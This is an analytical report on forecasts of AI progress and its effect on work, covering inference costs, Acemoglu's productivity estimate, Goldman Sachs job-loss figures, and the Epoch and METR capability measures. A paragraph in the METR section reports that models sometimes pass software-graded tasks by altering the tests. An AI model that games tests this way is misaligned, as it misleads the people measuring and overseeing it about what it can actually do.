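Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, accepts that reasoning models have improved but argues that a large part of the gain has to be paid for with each use. In his view, reinforcement learning helps mostly by teaching models to make good use of much longer reasoning, which makes inference (running the model to produce an answer) more expensive. Developers pay for inference every time a model is used, while they can spread the one-time cost of training over all their customers.

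Ord took his numbers largely from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. On AIME, a mathematics contest for high-school students, 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord concluded that reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference. He estimated that a gain as large as one GPT generation would take about a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

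Reinforcement learning was still good value at first because developers were doing so little of it. If it accounts for 1% of a training bill, doing ten times as much adds only about 9% to the total. Once it costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought in October 2025 that the leading companies were close to this point.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that much of the gain comes through longer outputs, but disputes the inference cost burden and Ord's estimate of the slope. Ord had only a few points to estimate from, on charts from which OpenAI had removed the horizontal-axis numbers. In a separate study at a much smaller scale, one reinforcement-learning method improved more than twice as steeply as another, so better methods could change his estimate a great deal.

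The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability also falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December and cost roughly a third as much, despite its higher price per token. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given benchmark score had dropped very fast, although much of the progress at the frontier had relied on more expensive models.

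If these trends hold, high running costs would delay effects on work rather than prevent them. A job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later. Epoch AI cautions that the trend may overstate the abilities of small, cheap models, which tend to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that longer tasks also cost more when people do them. Suppose a model costs $10 to run on a task for which a person would charge $60, and its successor costs $80 on one for which a person would charge $480. The cost per task has risen eightfold, but it is still a sixth of what the person would charge. Ord's worry applies only if that fraction rises. Redwood Research suspects that the fraction mostly did not rise in 2025, but it illustrates the point with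 invented data, so the question is still open.

### GPT-4.5, Llama 4 and GPT-5

The critics drew much of their support from the models of 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February, and users widely considered it a disappointment. According to *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes, it cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o per input token and ten times as much per output token. OpenAI conceded in its own report that the model was "not a frontier model". Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

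GPT-4.5 had about ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, and it improved at least as much as the trend in earlier models predicted. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* estimated the expected gain from eight of Meta's Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Users were still disappointed, and because the model had performed as predicted, their disappointment supports the complaint about diminishing returns better than a failed training run would have.

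Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth is a similar case. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), it used more than three times GPT-4's training compute but did not clearly beat the best models from rival companies. Neither model shows that compute had stopped helping, because rivals were using their compute on better methods.

GPT-5 followed in August. *GPT-5 the reverse DeepSeek moment* describes a botched release, after which people in Washington quickly decided that the model was a failure and that AI would not improve much further. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, making it the first GPT model to use less than its predecessor. It attributes this to post-training, the stage after pre-training that includes reinforcement learning, having become a cheaper way to improve models. In its rough illustration, a model with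 $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training could match an older model with $200 million of pre-training. OpenAI was also short of time and chips. *RL environments and RL for science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o.

This is good evidence that larger pre-training runs had become a poor use of money in 2025, but it counts against the idea that progress was stopping. Epoch AI found that GPT-5's 50% time horizon was 25 times GPT-4's, while GPT-4's had been 36 times GPT-3's. OpenAI achieved this comparable gain without enlarging the pre-trained model. Progress at the frontier has sped up since 2024, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The company credits "big bets" on pre-training as well as reinforcement learning, so it evidently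 had not given up on pre-training.

### What the critics now predict

Marcus's and LeCun's views no longer depend on progress stopping. Marcus allows that the models may be improving, but doubts that they will improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. He also holds that pure language models will not reach AGI without symbolic methods, according to Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*. He counts a model with a harness as a hybrid, so even a very capable agent would not refute that claim unless the model did equally well without the harness. If a robot controlled by a language model learned housework from a few hours of practice, that would be strong evidence against LeCun's view, but continued failure at housework would not show that progress in office work was slowing.

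The value of pre-training should become clearer when developers attempt much larger runs. You did not expect a new run of 10^27 operations, roughly the size GPT-5 would have been on the old trend, until 2027. Giving that model and a smaller one the same post-training would help show how much the extra pre-training contributed. If the larger model were only slightly better, the critics would have been right about pre-training.

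Ord has made the most testable forecast. In February 2026, he predicted in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* a bit of slowdown that year and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thought developers could still increase reinforcement learning about a hundredfold before the cost became prohibitive, and new data centres were about to open. Rapid gains in 2026 are therefore only weak evidence against his forecast.

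Ord also warned that METR's time horizons might keep rising only because developers spent more on each attempt, and that benchmarks overstate progress on work that software cannot grade. A fairer test would track the longest task a model can complete for a fixed fraction of what a person would charge. His forecast will look wrong if that length keeps growing at its recent pace through 2028, and right if only the time horizons measured without a spending limit do.

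## The view that capable models would change work slowly

Someone could accept every forecast of rapid progress in AI and still expect work to change over decades. The fullest case for this position is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" in the sense that it is comparable to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly every workplace but took a long time to do so.

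In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor said they expect slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". They therefore called it strange that interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed people. By the same reasoning, they wrote, a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their view.

### Four processes at four speeds

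Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new model to changed work into four processes, each with its own speed: invention, product development, adoption and reorganisation.

Invention means developing a model that can read an insurance claim and judge whether the policy covers it. Benchmarks measure this part, and it can advance in months. However, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference list "herding", where researchers crowd into the same few ideas, as something that slows even invention.

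Next, someone has to turn the model into a product that works with the insurer's files and payment system. The usual obstacle is reliability. A model that decides 95% of claims correctly would do well on a test, but an insurer with 10,000 claims a week would get 500 wrong decisions and would not know which ones. Neil Thompson, who studies the economics of AI at MIT, made a similar point in Goldman Sachs' *How will AI impact the labor market*, a podcast recorded in June 2026. Nobody worries that Excel will multiply two numbers wrongly, so a firm can build it into a process and stop checking it. AI can do far more kinds of task, but a firm can't yet leave it unchecked.

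Adoption can go only as fast as claims handlers learn what the product is good for and when to overrule it. Reorganisation is slower still, because many people must agree to it. The insurer may have to change who signs off a payment, and a regulator may have to decide who is liable for a wrongful refusal. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay.

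Slow adoption can also hold back invention. Narayanan argues that models have learned what they can from the internet and must now learn from use. Self-driving cars, for example, took decades to develop. A company needs experience on real roads to make its cars safe, but it can't put many cars on the road until they are safe.

Thompson adds two conditions for automation beyond a capable model. The model needs the right information, which in a doctor's office includes confidential records, and the finished system has to cost less than the people it replaces. He therefore expects large businesses to automate before small ones, and many minor tasks to be automated much later, if at all.

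Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to AI that improves itself, which the *AI 2027* scenario depends on. They think such a system would still face the same obstacles, because most of them lie outside the model. This is probably their most contestable claim. A regulator's timetable does lie outside the model, but a good enough model could write the software that connects it to an insurer's files.

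They offer few dates. They expect the world in 2027 to look much like it did in 2025, and they decline to describe 2035 or 2045. But Narayanan says in his slides that the transformative effects will unfold "over decades".

### Electric motors in factories

The historical model for this view comes from the economic historian Paul David. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), he used the electrification of factories to explain why computers had not yet raised measured productivity.

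In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them, regardless of the order of the work. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This brought little advantage, as an account from the technical publisher O'Reilly notes. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, often on a single floor, and stop one machine without stopping the others. But this usually required a new building, and an owner whose old factory still made money had little reason to abandon it.

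Factory productivity did not rise much until the 1920s, about forty years after inventors had built usable electric motors, according to a summary of the normal-technology debate. Power stations opened in New York and London in the early 1880s, yet only half of factories and homes used electricity in the 1920s, according to Inc. Russia's report on a 2026 essay by the economist Daron Acemoglu. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains from steam also came slowly, arriving only after 1830, partly because the industries that used it were at first a small part of the economy.

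On this comparison, a firm that gives each employee a chatbot without changing anyone's job is like the factory owner who attached an electric motor to the old shafts. The firm might save some time on emails and first drafts, but the larger gains would come from redesigning the work, which it would have to discover how to do.

### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize, quantified the slow view in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first released in 2024. He estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

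He relied on Hulten's theorem, which implies that if a technology makes some tasks cheaper, the gain for the whole economy is roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average saving on them. For example, a 10% saving on tasks that make up 5% of the economy produces a gain of about 0.5%. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares his inputs with those of the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula in the same year.

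| Factor | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% |
| Share of exposed tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value of that work | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Acemoglu's first two factors give the share of the economy's work that AI would affect within ten years: 20% × 23% = 4.6%. The next two give the saving on that work. AI cuts labour costs by 27%, but labour accounts for only 53.5% of the value, so the overall saving is 27% × 53.5%, or 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a total gain of 0.66% over the ten years. This is less than 0.07% a year, which would be hard to detect in national statistics. He thought the gain could be even smaller, below 0.53%, because many complex tasks are hard to automate.

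Aghion and Bunel's answer is ten times larger, although none of their inputs is more than three times his. The differences multiply.

Later models have probably made some of Acemoglu's factors more outdated than others. He took the exposed share, 20%, from the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. In September 2026, Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* reported an estimate by Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School and the consulting firm Accenture that AI could automate or assist with 41% of all work tasks. Replacing 20% with 41% in the formula and keeping his other factors gives a gain of 1.4% over ten years. The substitution is rough, because Fuller counts tasks and Acemoglu weights them by their share of GDP. Korinek and colleagues put the share that AI could affect in mid-2026 at only 14%, so researchers do not agree that 20% is now too low.

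The 23% looks more dated. Acemoglu took it from a study of computer vision, where a firm often had to pay for a system built for a single task. A general-purpose language model costs much less to adapt, and the price of a given level of ability has been falling quickly. In his 2026 essay, Acemoglu instead defends a figure of about a quarter by pointing to how slowly electricity and computers spread. This figure is a forecast of adoption, so cheaper models alone would not overturn it.

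The 27% saving is an average from two experiments in which early chatbots helped people with writing and customer service. An agent that completes the whole task might save more. But Acemoglu argues that the gains are smaller in real firms than in the laboratory, partly because engineers spend a lot of time fixing AI-written code. Better models have given little reason to change the figure for the labour share.

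Even if firms automated every exposed task within the decade, raising the second factor to 100%, the gain would be only 2.9%. The formula would yield a transformative gain only if models could do a wider range of work or save much more on each task. It also leaves out new products and faster scientific research, which many optimists think will matter most.

Acemoglu stands by his forecast that AI will take over about 5% of work in ten years and add about 1.5% to GDP, though he concedes that models have improved faster than he expected. He calls the 5% "no more than a guesstimate", according to Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’*.

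Productivity and jobs can move differently, and he is less reassuring about jobs. On the Goldman Sachs podcast, he predicted net losses of "less than two to four percent" within five years. He expects losses to stay within that range mainly because large employers can't yet buy reliable, ready-made applications, or what he called a Microsoft Office version of AI. Programming is an exception, because programmers can write good prompts and correct the mistakes themselves. He considers routine office work the most vulnerable, and counts about 8 or 9 million American workers in customer service and back offices.

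A loss of 2–4% would still be serious, since it amounts to 3.3 to 6.7 million jobs in a workforce of about 167 million. By comparison, Harvard Gazette cites estimates that competition from Chinese imports eliminated 1.5 to 2 million US jobs between 2000 and 2007, and those losses devastated many manufacturing towns.

In October 2026, Acemoglu also warned that unemployment could triple within ten years in the worst case, if policymakers and businesses did nothing, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Triple Unemployment In Next Decade*. That would raise it from about 4% to about 12%. He said AI was transforming many sectors at once within a year or two, whereas the first phase of the Industrial Revolution took about 80 years. He was describing a worst case, not making a forecast, but his remarks don't fit well with the comparison to electricity, and they suggest he is less sure of a slow change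 than his calculation implies.

### The part of a job that does not speed up

Acemoglu objects to treating a job as a single task. Infobae's *El Nobel de Economía, Daron Acemoglu, no cree los empleados sean reemplazados* (2026) gives his example of an X-ray technician. AI might take over some of the image processing, but the technician also collects patients' histories, organises documents and talks to other staff.

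The tasks that AI does not speed up limit how much faster a whole job can get. If AI makes 70% of a job ten times faster and leaves the other 30% unchanged, work that used to take 100 hours takes 37, with 7 hours for the first part and 30 for the second. The whole job is then 2.7 times faster. A better model that still left the 30% unchanged could not add much, because even if the 70% took no time at all, the job would be only 3.3 times faster.

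If the unchanged part of the job shrinks from 30% to 20%, and the rest stays at ten times its old speed, the whole job runs at 3.6 times its original speed. With 10% unchanged it runs at 5.3 times, and with nothing unchanged it runs at ten times. Removing the last 10% adds more speed than going from 30% to 10%. The slow view is right that a few tasks that are hard to speed up can hold back the gains for years, but progress on those tasks could later bring a large change quickly.

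Bottlenecks also protect jobs less than people often assume. If employees work 2.7 times as fast, a firm with 100 of them and a fixed amount of work needs only 37. It keeps all 100 only if customers buy 2.7 times as much. The effect on pay depends on which tasks remain. Thompson points out that satellite navigation took over knowing the routes, the most expert part of a taxi driver's job. Many more people could then drive for a living, and wages fell. Spelling checkers took over the least expert part of proofreading, and the number of proofreaders fell while their pay rose.

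People who expect slow change often cite radiology. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Narayanan replies that official projections show the profession growing for decades, and that this growth does not seem to be due to any identified ability at which radiologists still beat AI. If he is right, a job can survive even when a model matches people at its central task. But radiologists are licensed, and hospitals need someone to answer for a missed tumour. A firm that uses AI to write advertising copy faces no such requirements, so the example may not apply to ordinary office work.

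### Goldman Sachs and the next recession

Goldman Sachs's forecast falls between the slow view and the forecasts of sudden change. In a note of 22 October 2026, its economist Joseph Briggs estimated that AI could displace up to 9% of American workers, with slower hiring reducing employment by another 3% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). The 9% is about 15 million people over roughly ten years.

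Briggs assumes that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15%. iProUP's *Goldman Sachs estima cuántos trabajadores serán reemplazados por la IA* explains that, in past data, each percentage point of productivity gained from new technology raised job destruction by a total of 0.5 to 0.6 points over the following two years. At the higher rate, a 15% gain would raise job destruction by 9 points, counting everyone who loses a job, including those who soon find another.

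In August 2025, Briggs and a colleague had put the figure at 6–7%. According to Infobae's *Goldman Sachs prevé que la IA desplace a uno de cada once* (2026), the earlier figure measured how many people would be unemployed at a given moment, while the new one counts all the jobs destroyed over time. The increase therefore does not mean that Briggs had become much more pessimistic.

If the losses spread evenly, the economy could probably absorb them. Briggs says American employers create about 30 million jobs a year and destroy about 29 million. If AI displaced 15 million workers over ten years, that would be 1.5 million a year, which a 5% rise in job creation would offset. He expects AI to add less than one percentage point to unemployment in any year.

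But past losses were concentrated in recessions. Briggs found that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady while the economy grew, then dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover afterwards. He also studied 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, including film projectionists and bank tellers. Employment in them fell by an average of 25% in five years, and by an extra 4% for every point that national unemployment rose. He treats these extreme cases as a likely upper limit for AI's effect on employment.

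One reason, which two of Briggs's colleagues suggested in 2025, is that firms tend to put off restructuring while business is good, then use a recession to cut staff in their less productive areas. Adoption and displacement could therefore follow different timetables. A firm might spend five years learning to use AI without dismissing anyone, then find in a bad year that it can manage with far fewer people.

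If a recession brought forward just over half of Goldman's 15 million displacements, about 8 million people, or 5% of the workforce, would lose their jobs to AI within two years. That would be sudden by the standard used here, even though the technology had spread gradually. Past recessions are limited evidence that this would happen, because routine jobs are common in factories, which also cut staff in recessions for other reasons. Briggs's industry data show a small effect in the same direction. When national unemployment was already rising, a productivity gain from new technology raised it by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points more than at other times.

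### Why software agents might spread faster than motors

The best reply to the slow view is that a software agent may need much less reorganisation than an electric motor did. Factory owners had to put up new buildings, whereas an insurer already keeps its claims as digital files, which an agent can open with the programs the staff use now. This is the idea behind Aschenbrenner's "drop-in remote worker". Unlike a motor, an agent could also do some of the reorganising, for example by writing the missing software or documenting how the office handles unusual claims.

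People also took up chatbots very quickly. Narayanan notes in his slides that 40% of American adults were using generative AI within a few years of ChatGPT's release, but he adds that they used it for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. A worker who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user, but that is too little use for an employer to reorganise an office around. Even Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called the spread of AI through the economy "surprisingly slow" in February 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much*.

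The obstacles may also be temporary. Fuller says only about a third of firms' AI experiments succeed, and that employees without training use AI like a "glorified Google". He expects adoption to rise as cheaper and more specialised agents arrive. OpenAI already sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them adapt its models. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a sign that AI companies have accepted how hard adoption is, but sending engineers is also a way to speed it up.

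In *AI is not normal technology*, the blogger oliviahelens makes the more general objection that a gradual start would not mean AI's effects will keep resembling those of past technologies. The criticism is fair, because steam, electricity and computers are a small sample, and none of them could do part of the work of its own adoption. Even so, oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035.

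The number of users is a poor guide to whether adoption is fast enough to refute the slow view, for the reason Narayanan gives. The share of work that involves AI is a better guide, and Korinek and colleagues put it at about 1.4% for the American economy in mid-2026. Acemoglu's inputs imply 4.6% by about 2034, which would require the share to grow by about 16% a year.

If the share doubled every year instead, it would pass 4.6% in the spring of 2028, about six years early, and reach 11% by the middle of 2029. Growth that fast in several industries besides software would refute the comparison with electricity. A share of 4% at the start of 2030, as in the modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues, would be ahead of Acemoglu's schedule but would still leave 96% of work untouched. If the share reached 11%, the slow view could be right only about jobs, with firms using AI for a great deal of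 work but still employing about as many people.

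## How much each generation improved on the last

GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 by about as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, according to the few measurements that cover all three models. Many users thought the improvement was smaller when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and some took their disappointment as a sign that progress was ending. But progress had sped up in 2024, around the time OpenAI released the first reasoning models. It may have sped up again since late 2025, though most of the evidence comes from inside Anthropic.

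### The steps from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5

Few benchmarks suit all three models, because by the time GPT-5 came out, newer models had nearly solved most of the ones on which GPT-3 could do anything. For example, OpenAI's o3 scored 93% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and o4-mini scored 99% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Epoch AI therefore used different benchmarks for each step from one model to the next, picking ones that researchers often cited at the time and that the older model struggled with.

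Epoch AI found dramatic gains in both steps. But anyone who picks tests that the older model did badly on will tend to find a large gain, so this comparison can't show which step was larger. Epoch AI calls the approach naive. It measured gains in percentage points, although going from 90% to 95% on a test is arguably harder than going from 50% to 55%. On three of the tests, it had no scores for the original GPT-4 and used those of later versions, which probably makes the step to GPT-5 look smaller than it was.

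Time horizons allow a more direct comparison because METR puts all three models on one scale. GPT-4's horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, which is 5.2 doublings in about 34 months. GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's, or 4.6 doublings in about 29 months. In both cases the horizon doubled every six to seven months, so the step to GPT-5 was smaller mainly because less time had passed.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives a similar result. Epoch AI scores InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, at 104.6. It scores GPT-4 at 125.8 and GPT-5 at 150, so the steps are 21 and 24 points. But the InstructGPT estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 80 to 112, and the original GPT-3 was presumably weaker, so the step to GPT-4 could easily have been larger than the step to GPT-5.

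GPT-5 felt like a smaller step than GPT-4 largely because OpenAI and its rivals had released so many models in between. GPT-4 was about 7 points ahead of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, which most people had used for only a few months when GPT-4 came out. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, nine other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each set a new record on the index. The last of them, o3-pro, came out in June 2025 and was only 2.5 points behind GPT-5, which followed in August. Someone who had always used the best model available had therefore already seen about 21 of the 24 points gained between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

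Frequent releases make the same pace of progress look slower. If the record score rises by 14 points a year and a new model beats it every two months, each model improves on the last by only about 2.3 points. With one release a year, the same progress would appear as a 14-point jump. The reaction to GPT-5 is therefore poor evidence of a slowdown.

### The change of pace in 2024

Epoch AI's records since GPT-4 show that the step to GPT-5 was uneven. The table lists some of the models that set a new record, using an edition with data up to August 2026. Scores differ slightly between editions.

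| Model | Developer | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 126.2 | 121–130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 130.0 | fixed by definition |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141–144 |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145–149 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed by definition |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151–155 |
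| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156–161 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159–165 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159–166 |

The record score rose by less than 4 points in the fifteen months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then by 20 points in under fourteen months. Progress had clearly sped up within six months of mid-2024, when an observer could reasonably have thought it had nearly stopped.

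The turning point was around September 2024, when OpenAI released two early versions of o1. Epoch AI finds that the record has since risen at a steady 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length. Naam cites a rule of thumb that a gain of about 5 points corresponds to a doubling of METR's time horizon. By that rule, the time horizon doubles about every four months at 14 points a year and about every ten months at 6 points a year.

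Public models showed no clear further change of pace up to the summer of 2026. A line that rises 14 points a year from GPT-5's score reaches 161.7 on the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5. Newer models have come out since, including OpenAI's Astra 6.2 and Google's Gemini Neon, which thezvi's blog post *AI #196* describes as recent releases in late November 2026. The same line reaches about 168 at the end of that month. A record several points above or below that would suggest that progress had sped up again or slowed.

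Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether the apparent change in 2024 is real, using four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The analysts fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a definite date. They fitted each curve to the results up to a certain date, used it to predict the following months, then added the next result and repeated the process. This is a stricter test than checking which curve best fits the past, because a flexible curve can follow old data closely and still predict badly.

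On three of the measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast. Several curves that get steadily steeper also predicted well, so it is unclear whether progress sped up once or has kept accelerating. In a three-year forecast, a steady 14 points a year adds 42 points, but a curve that keeps steepening adds more, and the hyperbola has no upper limit.

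Epoch AI also checked whether the growing number of releases could have made progress look faster. It filled in values for the days between releases, so that months with many releases would not count for more than months with few, and the broad conclusions stayed the same.

The exception was WeirdML V2, where a single straight line with no acceleration predicted best. On this test, a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not recently trained models for such conditions. If so, the acceleration on the other tests partly reflects what developers chose to work on. The other possible explanation is a lack of data, because the scores cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

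The measures that sped up mostly test programming and mathematics, and progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without a checkable answer. It is also uncertain whether reasoning itself caused the acceleration, because within a few months developers also began to use more reinforcement learning and more compute for each answer. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that progress on its index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and that growth in METR's time horizons accelerated by 40% in October.

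### METR's time horizons since GPT-4

METR's time horizon estimates have grown from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In between, Lee lists 40 minutes for o1 and about 3 hours for GPT-5. The horizon doubled slightly faster than every six and a half months from GPT-4 to o1, and about every three and a half months from o1 to GPT-5.

The pace since GPT-5 is much less certain. Going from 3 hours to 12 in six months means a doubling every three months, but METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 hours to 66. At 5 hours, the doubling time since GPT-5 would be about eight months, a slowdown. At 66 hours, it would be about six weeks. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact. David Rein of METR also stressed how noisy the measurement is.

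The estimates are noisy mostly because there are too few long tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes, and the best models now complete some of the hardest tasks in the suite. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals for recent models. Two or three lucky successes can still change an estimate substantially.

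The suite's tasks were soon too short again. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a member of METR's staff wrote that by the end of 2026 it would no longer be plausible for agents to fail half of all 24-hour tasks. The writer also doubted that METR could build enough new software tasks of a similar kind to measure the best models' true horizons through the end of the year. Agents had already done some very well-specified jobs that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a web browser, though not perfectly. The much longer tasks in METR's revised suite of November 2026 should help, but it is hard to find experienced programmers who will spend a month on a timed test.

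A model's 50% horizon can also rise without much change in its reliability. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5 on its older suite, it estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a record at the time, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 50% horizon was nearly 11 times as long as the 80% horizon, when it is usually four to six times as long. An employer who needs work to be right most of the time would have noticed little improvement. Reliability may have improved more in the next few months, since Naam gives an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, but METR had changed its tasks in between, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

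The estimates also depend on how cheating is counted. Software scores the runs, and a model can sometimes pass without doing the task, for example by altering the test. If a model passed 55% of its runs on eight-hour tasks, but cheated to pass in 10% of all its runs, counting those runs as successes would give it a horizon of about 10 hours. Counting them as failures would reduce its success rate to 45% and its horizon to about 6 hours, and leaving them out would give a horizon of exactly 8 hours. (This assumes that the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon.) The choice matters more as models get better at cheating.

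### What the statistical reanalysis changes

In an October 2026 reanalysis, the statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for the models. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they question METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder by the same amount. They replaced this straight line with a flexible curve, estimated from the results of 26 models, that could level off wherever the data supported it. The flexible curve was better overall at predicting success on results they had held back for testing.

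METR had tried flexible curves without improving its predictions, probably because it fitted a separate one to each model. Nguyen and Fithian used a single curve for all models, which assumes that the same tasks are hard for every model. Their version also depends on METR's human times, 29% of which were set by experts rather than averaged from timed attempts.

GPT-4's horizon was 4 minutes and o1's was 40, a gap of 3.3 doublings. Of these, 2.9 fall between 4 and 30 minutes, a range in which longer tasks were hardly any harder. The models therefore probably improved less in 2023 and 2024 than METR's chart suggests, which fits the ECI, which barely rose between GPT-4 and the middle of 2024. Above 30 minutes, difficulty again increases steadily with task length, so this criticism applies less to the growth since o1. If anything, the reanalysis makes the change of pace around the first reasoning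 models look sharper.

### How soon models might complete month-long tasks

A difference of a few months in the doubling time can change a forecast by about two years. Going from a horizon of one hour to a working month of 167 hours (based on 2,000 hours a year) takes 7.4 doublings. At tenfold growth a year, roughly the pace from o1 to GPT-5, the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and reaches a working month in about 27 months. At seven months per doubling, the original estimate by Kwa and colleagues, it takes about 52 months.

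The best models passed one hour between o1 and GPT-5. If they did so in February 2025, they would reach month-long tasks in about May 2027 at the faster pace and June 2029 at the slower one. A more recent starting point changes these dates. The table uses METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 and both ends of its interval.

| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | Months at 3.6 per doubling | Months at 7 per doubling |
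|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 7.4 | 27 | 52 |
| 5 hours | 5.1 | 18 | 35 |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | 14 | 27 |
| 66 hours | 1.3 | 5 | 9 |

Starting from a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, month-long tasks would come within reach in the spring of 2027 at the faster pace and in the spring of 2028 at the slower one. The uncertainty about the starting point matters at least as much as the difference in pace. At the faster pace, a true horizon of 66 hours would have put month-long tasks within reach by the summer of 2026, while a true horizon of 5 hours would delay them until the summer of 2027. At the slower pace, a true horizon of 5 hours would delay them until early 2029.

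These dates assume a 50% success rate. If the horizon for 80% success is a fifth as long, it needs another 2.3 doublings to reach the same length, which adds about eight months at the faster pace and sixteen months at the slower one.

The calculation also assumes that the doubling time stays constant. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that many people expect it to shrink. They argue that a model that can plan a task of several weeks and correct its own mistakes has most of what it needs for a task of several months. This is plausible for planning, but long projects also depend on knowledge gained along the way, such as why an earlier design failed. Ord's argument about the rising cost of reinforcement learning suggests longer doubling times. These measurements are too noisy to show either trend.

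If models can complete month-long tasks by 2027, that would be early in the five-year window of Amodei's forecast, while 2029 would be late. Either date is compatible with some forecasts of broad effects on work "within a few years". But METR's horizons cover well-specified software tasks, so a month-long horizon does not mean that a model can do a month of an ordinary employee's job.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

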